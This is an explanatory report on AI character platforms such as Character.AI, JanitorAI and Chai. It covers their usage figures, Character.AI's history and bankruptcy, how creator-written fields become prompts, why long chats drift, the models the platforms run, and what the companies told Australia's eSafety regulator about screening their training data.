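# AI character platforms: what is publicly known about them, what is not, and the safety questions that follow

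## What character platforms are and who uses them

An AI character platform is a website or app where users write personalities for a chatbot and publish them for other users to talk to. Character.AI is the best known. Others include JanitorAI, SpicyChat, PolyBuzz, Talkie, Chub AI and Chai. The characters include film heroes, celebrities, historical figures, therapists and trip planners, and one platform can list hundreds of thousands of them. *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) treats publication as the key feature. A creator puts a character on a public list, and strangers hold separate conversations with it.

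A visitor picks a character, reads a short profile and starts typing. The profile usually has a description, some tags and a count of the messages or chats the character has received. On Character.AI the character normally speaks first, with a greeting that its creator wrote. After that, the platform's software generates every reply without the creator's involvement.

Companion apps such as Replika and Nomi instead give each user one or a few private AI partners, which the user does not publish. General assistants such as ChatGPT normally answer in their own voice and mostly help with tasks. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes Character.AI from both on these grounds. In practice the uses overlap, since a Character.AI user can talk to the same character every night for a year, much as a Replika user would. Surveys also group Character.AI with companion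 apps. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, cited in *AI as Entertainment* (2026), 73% had used an "AI companion", a term that included both Character.AI and Replika.

Character platforms also resemble social media. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, note that Character.AI has user profiles, followers and user-made content, although its users interact almost entirely through each other's chatbots. Because users make the characters, the cause of an unwanted response may lie with the creator, the company or the person chatting. Kieserman and colleagues found no clear consensus among users about who is responsible.

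### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer trains it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers (the model's weights) until the program becomes good at predicting what comes next. To write a reply, the model takes in some text, assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The same model usually plays many characters, with different input text for each.

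That text becomes part of the prompt. Suppose a creator writes that Captain Moreau commands a whaling ship, distrusts landsmen and speaks in short sentences. A user types, "Where are we headed?" The platform joins the creator's text, the conversation so far and the new question into one long prompt, and the model continues it with a reply such a captain might give. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), the name, description, definition and greeting in Character.AI's creation form function as prompts. The context window limits how much text a model can take in at once, and therefore how much of a long conversation still reaches it. Many platforms sell subscriptions with a larger context window.

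A company fine-tunes a finished model by training it further on chosen examples, such as role-play dialogues, which shifts its weights towards that kind of writing. Unlike a creator's prompt, which affects one character, fine-tuning affects every character that runs on the model. According to Wei and colleagues, platforms often fine-tune existing models to keep characters consistent and to allow less restricted dialogue, including sexually explicit dialogue. They warn that this training may undo safety behaviour that the original developer built in.

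A classifier reads a message and returns a category or a score. Wei and colleagues used one called MD-Judge, which rates an answer from 1 to 5, and counted scores of 3 or more as unsafe. A platform can run a classifier on the user's message, the reply or the character's description, and block whatever scores too high. A stricter cut-off catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless fiction. Role-play is difficult for these filters. Blake and colleagues mention that classifiers at the AI company Anthropic frequently mislabelled Dungeons & Dragons games as harmful content.

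### The platforms and their traffic

Wei and colleagues chose the platforms for their study from toolify.ai, a directory of AI products that estimates monthly visits. They took 16 of the most popular entries in its AI character category and left out companion apps.

| Platform | Monthly visits |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | more than 100 million |
| JanitorAI | 102.8 million |
| SpicyChat | 34.4 million |
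| PolyBuzz | 19.1 million |
| LoveScape | 17.2 million |
| CrushOn.AI | 16.2 million |
| Chub AI | 10.6 million |
| Joyland | 6.4 million |
| Talkie | 4.9 million |
| GirlfriendGPT | 4.7 million |
| NSFWLover | 1.4 million |
| Dream Companion | 1.2 million |
| rprp.ai | 800,000 |
| Dopple.ai | 800,000 |
| CraveU AI | 772,000 |
| Botify AI | 508,000 |

The estimates count visits, not people, so someone who opens JanitorAI every evening adds about thirty a month. They cover only web traffic, which understates any service that people mostly use through a phone app, and they omit Chai altogether. Character.AI's figure is a lower bound, so it is unclear from this list whether it or JanitorAI gets more visits. The other 15 platforms together received roughly 220 million visits a month, nearly half of them at JanitorAI. Most earlier studies examined only one platform or a few, as Wei and colleagues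 note.

*Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, instead measures which services people reported using. Character.AI accounts for 33.1% of reported use and Chai for 7.9%. Another 38.6% went to services grouped as "Others", many of which work in a similar way.

Some large companies have put characters inside products that people already use. Meta introduced 28 AI characters across Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp in September 2023, according to Sacra's *Meta's Distribution Advantage Over Character.AI*, an investor-research page. Meta's AI Studio also lets users make their own characters. Texas's attorney general began investigating AI Studio and Character.AI on the same day in August 2025, according to PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures*. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users publish customised chatbots, which Lee and Joseph consider a similar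 arrangement, and the gaming platform Roblox hosts AI characters. Rankings of character websites miss this activity because a visit to Instagram is counted the same way whether or not the person talks to a character there.

### A short history of Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, two former Google engineers, founded Character.AI in 2021. By 2023 it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). In 2024 both founders and dozens of employees returned to Google in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Harrison Dupré, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Weeks later Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties have since settled. In all, at least seven families have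 sued (Smalley, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, 2026). In November 2025 the company ended open-ended chat for users under 18. It filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). Koebler reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. As of December 6, 2026, it was waiting for a court hearing on its sale, scheduled for December 7 and 8 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

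### How many people use Character.AI

Most published figures come from Character.ai or people who worked there. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive in 2025, put average use at 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That would place it between Instagram, at 70 minutes, and YouTube, at 84. Other figures differ, sometimes by a lot.

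| Date | Monthly users | Average time a day | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | over 20 million | more than an hour | Lee and Joseph, who cite *The New York Times* for the user count |
| 2025 | 20 million | 80 minutes | Karandeep Anand, chief executive, in The Decoder |
| July 2025 | 20 million | about 75 minutes | Sacra; Blake and colleagues attribute the 75 minutes to the company |
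| August 2025 | 20 to 28 million | not given | an estimate cited in *AI as Entertainment* |
| Undated | over 20 million | about two hours | Noam Shazeer, co-founder, cited by Blake and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 12 million | about two hours | the US Trustee, in a court filing that Smalley reported |

No auditor has publicly verified any of these numbers, and none comes with a definition of an active user. The daily average would be much lower if the company counted everyone who opened the app that month than if it counted only people who chatted that day, so 75 minutes and two hours could both be accurate.

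The figure of 12 million users very probably came from the company, although it appears in a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcy cases. That office does not measure app traffic, and its filing also describes Character.AI as a "first-in-kind super intelligence entertainment platform", which sounds like the company's own marketing. A drop from 20 million to 12 million would fit with the end of open-ended chat for minors, but it could also reflect a change in how users were counted, or users leaving for other reasons.

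*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the platform had more than 21 million accounts in the United States alone, 2.1 million of them in minors' names. The US figure exceeds the Trustee's worldwide total of monthly users, presumably because many accounts are dormant and some people have more than one.

Counts of characters vary even more. Blake and colleagues give a figure of more than 10 million and Kieserman and colleagues give 18 million, both taken from other sources. ETCentric's *Character.AI Launches AI-First Social Platform Named ‘Feed’* quotes a 2025 *Forbes* article that counted more than 100 million characters from over three million creators. The *Forbes* total includes private and experimental characters, which may explain much of the gap.

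Two research teams independently counted characters using programs that visited Character.AI's public pages. Lee and Joseph collected about 3 million characters between July 2024 and January 2025, taking no more than five from any one creator. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5,761,412 characters by 337,863 creators between April and August 2025. These are the only counts here that do not rely on the company's statements, and they are minimums because such programs find only pages they can reach from other pages. Use was uneven in the larger collection, where the median character had received 733 messages, while the median among the 1,468 most popular characters with English descriptions was nearly 29 million.

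More than half of users were 24 or younger, according to data from the web-analytics firm SimilarWeb cited by Lee and Joseph, and Anand has said that half are women. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official community on the chat service Discord. Half were aged 13 to 17, 61.9% were female or non-binary, and 59% had created characters. People who join a product's fan community are enthusiasts, so these shares do not apply to users in general.

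Kieserman and colleagues read 2,468 character descriptions and more than 2,000 Reddit posts, and found mostly romantic role-play and collaborative storytelling. They dispute the common idea that people mainly want companionship from the characters. Using a deliberately cautious method, Lee and Joseph linked roughly one character in four to an existing fictional or real-life fandom.

### The view from outside

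Researchers have learned all this from outside the service. Kieserman and colleagues studied the text creators typed, which shows how a creator wanted a character to behave but not how it behaves. That text is now harder to access because the public site map they started from no longer exists. Wei and colleagues put test questions to the characters and measured the replies, but they couldn't tell from a bad reply alone whether the creator's text, the fine-tuning or a weak filter was at fault. Some platforms let users choose the language model and adjust its settings, while others disclose no technical details. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes research on what happens inside Character.AI's conversations as still limited.

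A character platform consists of the creator's description of the character, the language model, the training on users' reactions, the filters, the age checks and the stored conversations. Which of these can outsiders inspect, and for which must they rely on what the company says?

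## How a user's description becomes a character

The creator's description is the easiest part of a character platform for an outsider to examine, because anyone with an account can open the creation form. On Character.AI, only the name and greeting are required. Kieserman and colleagues recorded the form's text fields and their length limits in 2025.

| Field | Required | Maximum length | Purpose |
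|---|---|---|---|
| Name | yes | 20 | identifies the character in chats and listings |
| Greeting | yes | 4,096 | opens each new conversation |
| Tagline | no | 50 | appears beside the name in listings |
| Description | no | 500 | gives the character's traits, history and mannerisms |
| Definition | no | 32,000 | gives free-form instructions on backstory, speech and behaviour |

A creator on Character.AI can publish a character after typing one sentence, or write a definition of roughly 5,000 words. The creation form also offers a picture, a voice, up to five tags and an option that makes the model vary the greeting for each new chat. Character.AI checks the entries for slurs and profanity. The company designed the form for one character, but many creators use it for a whole family or classroom.

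The creator then chooses who can find the character. Characters are public by default. An unlisted character doesn't appear in the site's search, but anyone with the link can open it, and only the creator can open a private one. A separate box, "Keep Character Definition Private", hides a public character's definition.

JanitorAI's form looks similar, but the public biography is only for human readers and the model never receives it, according to *The Basics*, JanitorAI's help page for creators. Creators write the model's instructions in a required "Personality" box and an optional "Scenario" box. Those instructions could therefore have nothing to do with the biography a visitor reads.

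JanitorAI also lets the person chatting choose which language model plays the character, so its advice to creators is about what "most LLMs" can handle. Wei and colleagues found that platforms of this kind may let users adjust the maximum length of a reply and the temperature. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often. The same character can therefore be terse and predictable for one user and rambling for another, without any change to the creator's text.

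### From the form to the prompt

The best evidence of how Character.AI combines these pieces is *Prompt Poet*, a software library the company released in 2024. It treats a prompt as P = f(T, D, L), where T is a template that fixes the order of the pieces, D is the data that fills the template, and L is the maximum length in tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes.

In the library's Character.AI example, the prompt opens with the date and the character's name, title and description. The definition follows, split into lines attributed to a "narrator". The prompt then gives the user's persona (a short self-description), any message the user has pinned, and the recent conversation. It ends with the character's name and a colon, so the model writes what the character says next.

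In an invented example of this layout, a creator names a character Silas Crane and gives him the tagline "Keeper of Gannet Rock". The description reads, "I've kept this light for thirty years and I don't care for visitors." The greeting is "Door's open. Wipe your boots." The definition has two lines: Silas speaks in short sentences and grumbles about the weather, and he is kinder than he sounds and always offers visitors soup.

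A user called Ines, whose persona describes her as a student who has missed the last boat, opens a chat. She reads the greeting and asks whether she can stay until the storm passes. The platform builds one text containing, in order, the date, Silas's name, the tagline, the description, the two lines of the definition, Ines's persona, the greeting and her question. The text ends with "Silas Crane:", and the model might continue, "Suppose so. Soup's on the stove. Don't touch the lamp." The clipped sentences and the soup come from the definition. The creator never mentioned a lamp, but the model's training text included many mentions of lighthouses.

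Ines saw only the greeting and the public profile. If the creator had ticked the privacy box, Ines could not have known whether the soup came from the creator or the model.

Kieserman and colleagues tested part of this process from outside. They made 40 copies of one character and put the statement "I'm 21 years old" in only one field of each copy, either the tagline, the description, the greeting or the definition. When asked their age, 39 answered correctly and one refused, which is good evidence that all four fields reach the model. The team then made 50 more copies with conflicting ages in different fields, and no field consistently determined the answer. The more conflicting ages a character had, the more likely it was to give an age that appeared nowhere in the form.

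Other details are inferences. The library's example has no separate slot for the greeting, so the greeting is presumably the first message of the conversation. The "title" in the example is probably the field now labeled "tagline" on the form. Character.AI may also have changed its template since 2024. It is also unclear whether the company adds instructions above the creator's text. A simpler example in the library opens with a statement that the chatbot is "meant to be helpful and never harmful to humans", but the fuller Character.AI example has no such line.

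Replies also depend on more than the form. An older guide for Character.AI's creators, *character book*, lists four influences: the character's attributes, training from conversations (through star ratings, for example), the user's persona and the current conversation. It warns that a character built to play a word game may follow a user who changes the subject.

### Why long chats drift

A long conversation eventually exceeds the context window, so the platform has to leave something out. *Prompt Poet* lets a developer mark some pieces as removable and protect others. In one demonstration, a prompt with four messages exceeds its limit, so the library deletes the two oldest and keeps the instructions. It also deletes somewhat more than it needs to so that the servers can reuse earlier calculations for the next few replies. A character may therefore lose access to several messages at once.

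Chai has described a similar arrangement with a much smaller window. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, an undated Chaiverse guide for developers who submit models to the app, gives a default window of 512 tokens, or somewhat under 400 English words. The character's persona always stays in the prompt but can fill at most half of the window, and the software cuts any excess from the end. If a creator puts an important instruction in the last line of a long persona, the model might never receive it. As the real conversation grows, the software removes the creator's sample dialogue to make room.

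A longer definition also leaves less room for the conversation. JanitorAI calls the text that stays in the prompt "permanent tokens" and advises creators to use fewer than 2,500, because a character that exceeds this may forget sooner. Suppose a model has a context window of 4,000 tokens and each message takes 75. The last 20 messages fit alongside 2,500 permanent tokens, compared with the last 46 if there are only 500.

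Characters drift away from their definition even if it stays in the prompt, probably because it becomes a small part of a large text. After an hour with Ines, Silas's two lines of instructions might sit above several thousand words of conversation. If she has coaxed him into long, cheerful speeches, most of the text now shows a talkative Silas, and a program that predicts text will tend to continue in that style. Facts that came up only in conversation, such as the name of Ines's boat, disappear once the messages containing them drop out of the prompt. The greeting probably disappears the same way, although it may be the only thing the creator wrote.

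Young users complained about both problems in the Discord posts that Blake and colleagues studied. One asked Character.AI to "give us better memory". Another had made characters who used wheelchairs, but the model described them walking and running. A 13-year-old objected that characters kept getting jealous, contrary to their descriptions. Blake and colleagues attribute such failures to a model biased towards romance, weak memory and gaps in moderation. Those explanations are plausible, but the team did not test them.

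### What people create

Kieserman and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what creators write. They drew two English-language samples from their collection of 5.76 million characters. The popular sample combined the 1,000 characters with the most interactions and the 1,000 with the most upvotes, for a total of 1,468 without duplicates. The other sample was 1,000 characters chosen at random. Researchers classified the relationships by hand, with strong agreement between coders. A language model extracted simpler facts such as age and gender, and the team checked the model's output for 149 characters.

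| What the creator's text describes | Popular sample | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Relationship not clearly intimate or otherwise | 32% | 43% |
| Non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Obsessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |
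| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| Danger or forced closeness | 10% | 10% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

Each character falls into exactly one of the first three rows but can appear in several of the others. "Intimate" includes secret crushes as well as husbands and girlfriends, so 63% is not the share of sexual characters. "Violence" includes a character whom the creator merely calls ruthless, and the team did not find the language especially graphic. Romance, unequal power and violence were all more common among the popular characters than in the random sample. Characters from existing fandoms were less common among the popular ones, which suggests that creators' original characters do well.

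Creators usually gave the character more power than the user. In one popular example, the user is the assistant to a chief executive played by a K-pop singer. Lee and Joseph found the same tendency in their separate collection. Two annotators who did not know the study's purpose rated randomly chosen greetings, judging the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%.

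Only 344 of the popular characters' texts stated an age, and 21% of those included someone aged 13 to 17. That is about 72 texts, or 5% of the popular sample. These data do not support Kieserman and colleagues' statement, in their discussion, that an "overwhelming majority" of characters were explicitly underage. The true share of teenage characters is probably higher than 5%, given how many stories take place at school, but we can't tell from the study how much higher.

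The samples have gaps as well. The site map that supplied the first characters omitted some popular ones, including characters from *Harry Potter* and impersonations of real people such as Elon Musk. The researchers made up for this partly by visiting creators' pages. Character.AI began blocking the collection program midway, so the researchers switched to software that imitates an ordinary browser.

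### What young users want from characters

Blake and colleagues looked at purposes instead of descriptions. They observed Character.AI's Discord community for eight months from July 2024 and analysed 148 posts by people who identified themselves as under 18, though nobody verified their ages. The study groups young people's purposes under three headings:

- **Restoration** means seeking comfort or release. Users made "comfort bots" for exam nerves, break-ups and period pain, often from fictional characters they already loved.
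- **Exploration** means inventing and experimenting. One teenager developed a plot with a character that grew to the length of three books.
- **Transformation** means working out who one is. Some users made copies of themselves, and others recreated friends, teachers or family members.

The same person might use characters in all three ways in a week. One 14-year-old had made characters for role-play, vented to them at other times, and sometimes "created chaos with them". Many users moved between characters as their favourite shows changed, which does not match the image of a teenager attached to one artificial partner.

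The study also sorts characters into seven types. The Soother reassures, the Narrator runs a story with a large cast, and the Trickster allows taboo jokes and misbehaviour. The Icon copies a celebrity or a fictional figure, the Dark Soul brings anguish and moral complexity, the Proxy stands in for someone the user knows, and the Mirror resembles the user. A user may therefore write a dark description on purpose. Some teenagers wanted a story that would make them cry, and some complained that their villains kept developing morals. Others were upset when family characters made unprompted sexual advances.

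### Hidden definitions

People chatting with a character usually cannot read its definition, which is its longest and most detailed part. Wei and colleagues found that some profiles reveal the full definition, but most characters and platforms do not. Lee and Joseph used a program that visited public pages to collect characters on Character.AI, and found definitions for only 4% of them and longer descriptions for 33%. They took this to mean that creators rarely use these fields. The 4% is better read as a minimum, because the program would not have seen definitions that creators had hidden.

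There are good reasons to hide a character's definition. A visible definition could spoil a murder mystery by revealing who did it, and a rival could copy it in seconds. But hiding it also makes unwanted behaviour harder to explain. If Silas became possessive and tried to stop Ines leaving the lighthouse, she could not tell whether the creator had written that into his definition or the model had produced it without such an instruction. Some creators do write such instructions. One text in Kieserman and colleagues' collection describes a character who "never lets you leave the apartment".

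Creators face a similar problem, because they can see their own text but not the rest of the prompt. Kieserman and colleagues found creators on Reddit who were experimenting to learn how the fields affected replies. Some put disclaimers in their greetings saying they did not fully control what the character might say. A company could check this by comparing the full prompts with the replies in its own records.

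### How users find characters

Most platforms show anyone who opens the site a default list of characters, a search function and tags. Most also let new users choose what to filter out when they create an account. Wei and colleagues describe two common filters. One selects characters by gender, usually with only male and female as options, and the other hides adult content. The adult content filter works only if the platform's characters are labelled correctly. JanitorAI requires creators to label each character "Limited" or "Limitless" and allows up to ten tags.

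Character.AI also features characters on its home page and emails users in the name of characters they have not yet chatted with, a practice that Blake and colleagues call growth hacking. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, or adding content warnings like those on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own. They acknowledge that people may overlook warnings. A warning also covers only what the creator wrote, and the model's replies can go beyond that.

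None of these studies could establish how a platform decides which characters to show first. That choice could have a large effect, since 1.6% of the characters in Lee and Joseph's collection received more than 80% of all interactions. People may simply prefer those characters, but a prominent position also brings more chats, and if the platform ranks characters with more chats higher, an early lead could keep growing. Telling these explanations apart would require the company's records of which characters it showed to whom.

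Even the public counters are ambiguous. Lee and Joseph treat Character.AI's figure as a count of chats, while Kieserman and colleagues treat what appears to be the same figure as a count of messages. Someone who sends Silas 500 messages in a single chat would add one to the first count and 500 to the second. If the counter records messages, the top characters may have fewer but more persistent users than their totals suggest.

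## Which language models the platforms run, and what has been published about them

The language model behind a character is harder to examine than the creator's text. Someone chatting with Silas Crane usually can't tell which model wrote his last message or whether the company has switched models. Most public information comes from Character.AI's engineering posts, interviews with its executives, and *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety asked four companies about their practices between July and September 2025, including which types of model they ran.

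### Character.AI's early models and the cost of running them

Character.AI began by training its own models. It did both pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, and post-training, which includes fine-tuning for role-play. In a statement that Willison (2024) quotes, the company said its original goal of "personalized superintelligence" had required both.

In June 2024 the company published a technical post about inference, which means running a trained model to produce replies. *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI* (dsdanielpark, 2024) reports a load of more than 20,000 queries per second, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. At a constant rate that would be about 1.7 billion queries a day, so small savings on each reply add up to a lot of money.

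Much of the post concerns the key-value cache. To choose the next word, a model compares the latest token with earlier ones to find which of them matter, a calculation called attention. The model computes a "key" for each token, which it uses in the comparison, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on if the token is relevant. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the server saves them instead of recalculating them for every new word. This cache grows with the conversation and fills the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. A smaller cache per user lets one GPU serve more people at once.

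Character.AI reduced the cache in several ways:

- **Multi-query attention.** A model runs many attention calculations in parallel, called heads. In older designs each head has its own keys and values, but here all the heads in a layer share one set. AINews reports that this made the cache eight times smaller.
- **Sliding windows.** A model consists of many layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. Some of Character.AI's layers looked back only 1,024 tokens, so the server could discard their older keys and values. Other layers still covered the whole text.
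- **Sharing between layers.** Several layers used the same cache instead of each keeping its own.

Together these changes made the cache more than 20 times smaller, according to Best of AI's *Optimizing AI Inference at Character.AI*. If that total includes the eightfold saving, the windows and the sharing between layers shrank the cache by a further factor of about 2.5.

The company also kept each chat's cache in the server's ordinary memory between messages. Suppose Ines and Silas have exchanged 3,000 tokens and she sends 20 more. With a saved cache, the server processes only the 20 new tokens instead of all 3,020. Best of AI gives the "cache rate" as 95%, which presumably means the server could reuse saved work about 95% of the time.

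Character.AI also saved memory and time by using 8-bit arithmetic (int8) for the weights, the cache and the intermediate results. Models commonly store each number in 16 bits. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, but it uses half the memory and moves through the chip faster. Character.AI trained its models in int8 from the start, because rounding the weights of a model trained at higher precision can reduce its accuracy.

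A second post, written with the engineers who worked on Colfax Research's *FlashAttention-3 for Inference*, describes how a widely used attention program was adapted to these choices. One change groups the calculations of heads that share keys and values, so the chip doesn't reload the same data for each head. The post includes speed measurements on Nvidia's H100 GPU.

ZenML, in a database of engineering case studies, reports that Character.AI adopted multi-query attention after finding that it did not significantly reduce engagement. That test measured how much people chatted, not whether the characters' replies were accurate, safe or faithful to the creator's text.

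Outside researchers have tested a closely related design. *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention* combines sliding windows with sharing between layers, and reports large memory savings without a loss of quality. Databricks adds, in its explanation of the work, that too much sharing between the windowed layers damages a model's ability to use long texts. The experiments used the researchers' own models, so they don't show how well Character.AI's performed. They do suggest another possible cause of the forgetfulness that young users complained about, which is that a fact from early in a chat can still be in the prompt when most layers can no longer access it directly.

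### Kaiju and the later engineering posts

Character.AI described its in-house model family, Kaiju, in November 2025. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) lists models with 13 billion, 34 billion and 110 billion parameters. The models are "dense", meaning that they use all of their parameters for every token. The largest would take up about 220 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or about 110 at 8 bits. An H100 chip typically has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the parameters alone would take three chips at 16 bits and two at 8 bits.

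Kaiju also used multi-query attention and sliding windows. Ellis notes that multi-query attention can lower scores on some general benchmarks, a trade-off the company accepted for its purposes. Low-precision training reportedly matched the accuracy of a standard 16-bit format and ran up to 30% faster.

Ellis covers safety in one short paragraph. Before release, each model went through supervised fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning based on user feedback. An optional "classifier head", an extra output attached to the model, scored the safety of the user's messages. Ellis gives no test results, so readers can't tell how often a Kaiju model produced something harmful or how many dangerous messages the classifier missed.

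A post in December 2025 described the company's early pretraining work. Many machines training one model together constantly exchange gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight, and the network between them can become a bottleneck. Kim (2025), in *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining*, describes Squinch, co-founder Noam Shazeer's method for compressing each gradient to about 6 bits. Compared with 16 bits, that would cut the traffic by more than 60%. PulseAugur summarises another post, which presented Slonk, a system for sharing GPU clusters among researchers.

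These posts are useful to engineers, and other teams have built on them. But they are mostly about the speed and cost of producing replies, so a parent or regulator would learn very little from them about what the replies were likely to contain.

### The move to other developers' models

By the time the Kaiju post appeared, Character.AI had largely stopped building models from scratch. Its August 2024 statement said that "many more pre-trained models are now available" and that the company would make greater use of them alongside its own. According to ZenML, 32 researchers had also left for Google as part of the Google deal, including the entire pretraining team. Dominic Perella, then interim chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company had largely abandoned the race against better-funded developers, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b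 Google deal*.

In 2025, Perella's successor, Karandeep Anand, told *Wired* about the founders' aim of personalised superintelligence, "We are no longer doing that." Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that he named DeepSeek and Meta's Llama as examples of the open models the company now relied on. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Developers and journalists often call such models "open-source", although many developers keep the training data private.

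Character.AI continued to do its own post-training. *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models* (Pinkston, 2025) summarises an August 2025 post in which the company credited newly tuned open models with a significant rise in engagement. The company had used user feedback to tune them for coherence, novelty and emotional intelligence. It also used "ensemble inference", which generally means combining several models to produce replies. With such a system, two messages in the same chat could come from different models.

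One specific model is known through a supplier. *Technical Deep Dive*, about work that the cloud company DigitalOcean and the chipmaker AMD did for Character.AI, names Qwen3-235B Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The engineers doubled the number of queries per second that an eight-GPU server could handle, and the work led to a multi-year contract worth at least $10 million. A user who wanted to know which model was playing Silas would have had little reason to look there, and the document does not show what share of chats Qwen handled.

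### What four companies told the Australian regulator

eSafety's figures are the best available comparison between companies. Its notices divided models into four types. A company develops a proprietary model for its own exclusive use. A commercial baseline model is another developer's original release, and a commercial fine-tuned model is one that its developer had already tuned before releasing it. Members of the public produce community fine-tuned models and share them on sites such as Hugging Face.

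| Service | Proprietary | Commercial baseline | Commercial fine-tuned | Community fine-tuned | Smallest total that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% | none reported | 52% | 15% | 27 models |
| Chai | 44% | 22% | 33% | none reported | 9 models |
| Chub AI | none reported | none reported | none reported | 100% | 9 models |
| Nomi | 17% | 67% | none reported | 17% | 6 models |

eSafety published percentages but not totals. The last column is an inference from the arithmetic. For example, 9, 14 and 4 models out of 27 give Character.AI's 33%, 52% and 15%. That total also fits eSafety's other percentages for the company, except for one that is a point off. Some larger totals would fit as well, so these are minimums.

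About two-thirds of the models Character.AI ran in 2025 therefore came from elsewhere, which is consistent with what its executives had said. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* lists "AI models" among the assets going to the winning bidder. Many of these probably derive from open models that anyone can download, so the tuning Character.AI added is more likely to be the valuable part.

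The percentages count each model equally, however many replies it writes. If one of Character.AI's 27 models wrote 90% of the replies, it would still count for less than 4% of the total. The figures also include models that never write a reply, such as those that read text aloud or check it for safety. eSafety considered 67% of Chai's models outside the scope of its question about harmful outputs because they did not produce text, images or video. The figure of 44% proprietary models is therefore weak evidence of who made the model that writes Chai's dialogue.

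A company may call a model proprietary without having trained it from scratch. Nomi reported a proprietary model but told eSafety that it did no pretraining, so the model was presumably a tuned version of someone else's. Chai relied on an outside partner to host one of its proprietary models and to apply the safety measures.

It is particularly hard to tell which models Chai runs, because outside developers also submit models through Chaiverse. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter about AI engineering, reported that Chai was deploying more than 100 models a week and had cut its comparison tests from three or four weeks to three or four hours. That is hard to reconcile with a total of about nine. The figures probably differ because eSafety asked only about "stable" models, the main versions in production, and excluded those in testing. But Chai tests models on people using the app, so some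 users may have been chatting with models that were not counted in the regulator's figures.

On its website, Chai Research advertises a dataset of more than 4 billion messages between users and chatbots, and more than $16 million spent on computing. These figures indicate the size of the operation, but not which texts were used to train a particular model.

Other platforms get their models in different ways. JanitorAI users choose their own model. Talkie's owner, MiniMax, develops language models itself, so it is better placed than most to know what went into them.

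### Why a platform may not know its model's training data

eSafety warns that companies using outside models may not know which datasets the developers trained them on. The reason is practical. Suppose Alibaba or Meta releases an open model. A hobbyist downloads it, fine-tunes it on 50,000 role-play conversations copied from a forum, and uploads the result. A character platform then downloads that version and tunes it again on its own users' chats.

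The file that the platform downloads contains billions of weights but no list of the texts used to train the model. The platform can read anything the hobbyist wrote about the forum conversations, but the hobbyist might have written nothing. For the pretraining data, the hobbyist had only the original developer's general description. If some of the forum conversations were sexual stories about children, the platform might not find out until a character produced something similar.

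A company in this position can still test the model, filter what goes in and out, and check any data it adds. eSafety holds companies responsible for those steps regardless of who made the model. A company that trains its own model can also search the training data for harmful material and remove it before training.

eSafety asked the four companies whether they had done so, for both the initial training data and the data for fine-tuning. It was interested in child sexual exploitation and abuse material, self-harm material and pornography.

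| Service | Initial training data of proprietary models | Data for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Automated tools covered 79% of the models; another 11% used datasets that others in the industry had reviewed | Tools covered all models |
| Chai | Tools covered 75% of the models, which were all those in scope | Tools removed harmful text before training, and a "Family Friendly Score" penalised toxic outputs |
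| Chub AI | No proprietary models | Tools covered 11% of the models, for child abuse material only |
| Nomi | No initial training | A classifier looked for child abuse and self-harm material |

The question did not cover the remaining proprietary models at Character.AI and Chai because they did not generate text, images or video. Character.AI said it had screened the training data of its proprietary model for under-18s, and that all but one of its other proprietary models used the same data. For its proprietary models that handled something other than text, it relied on the earlier industry review.

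None of the companies checked the training data of their proprietary models with hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Chai and Nomi said they did not train on images, so the omission matters less for them. Chub AI fine-tuned 56% of its models itself and had added no new data since 2023.

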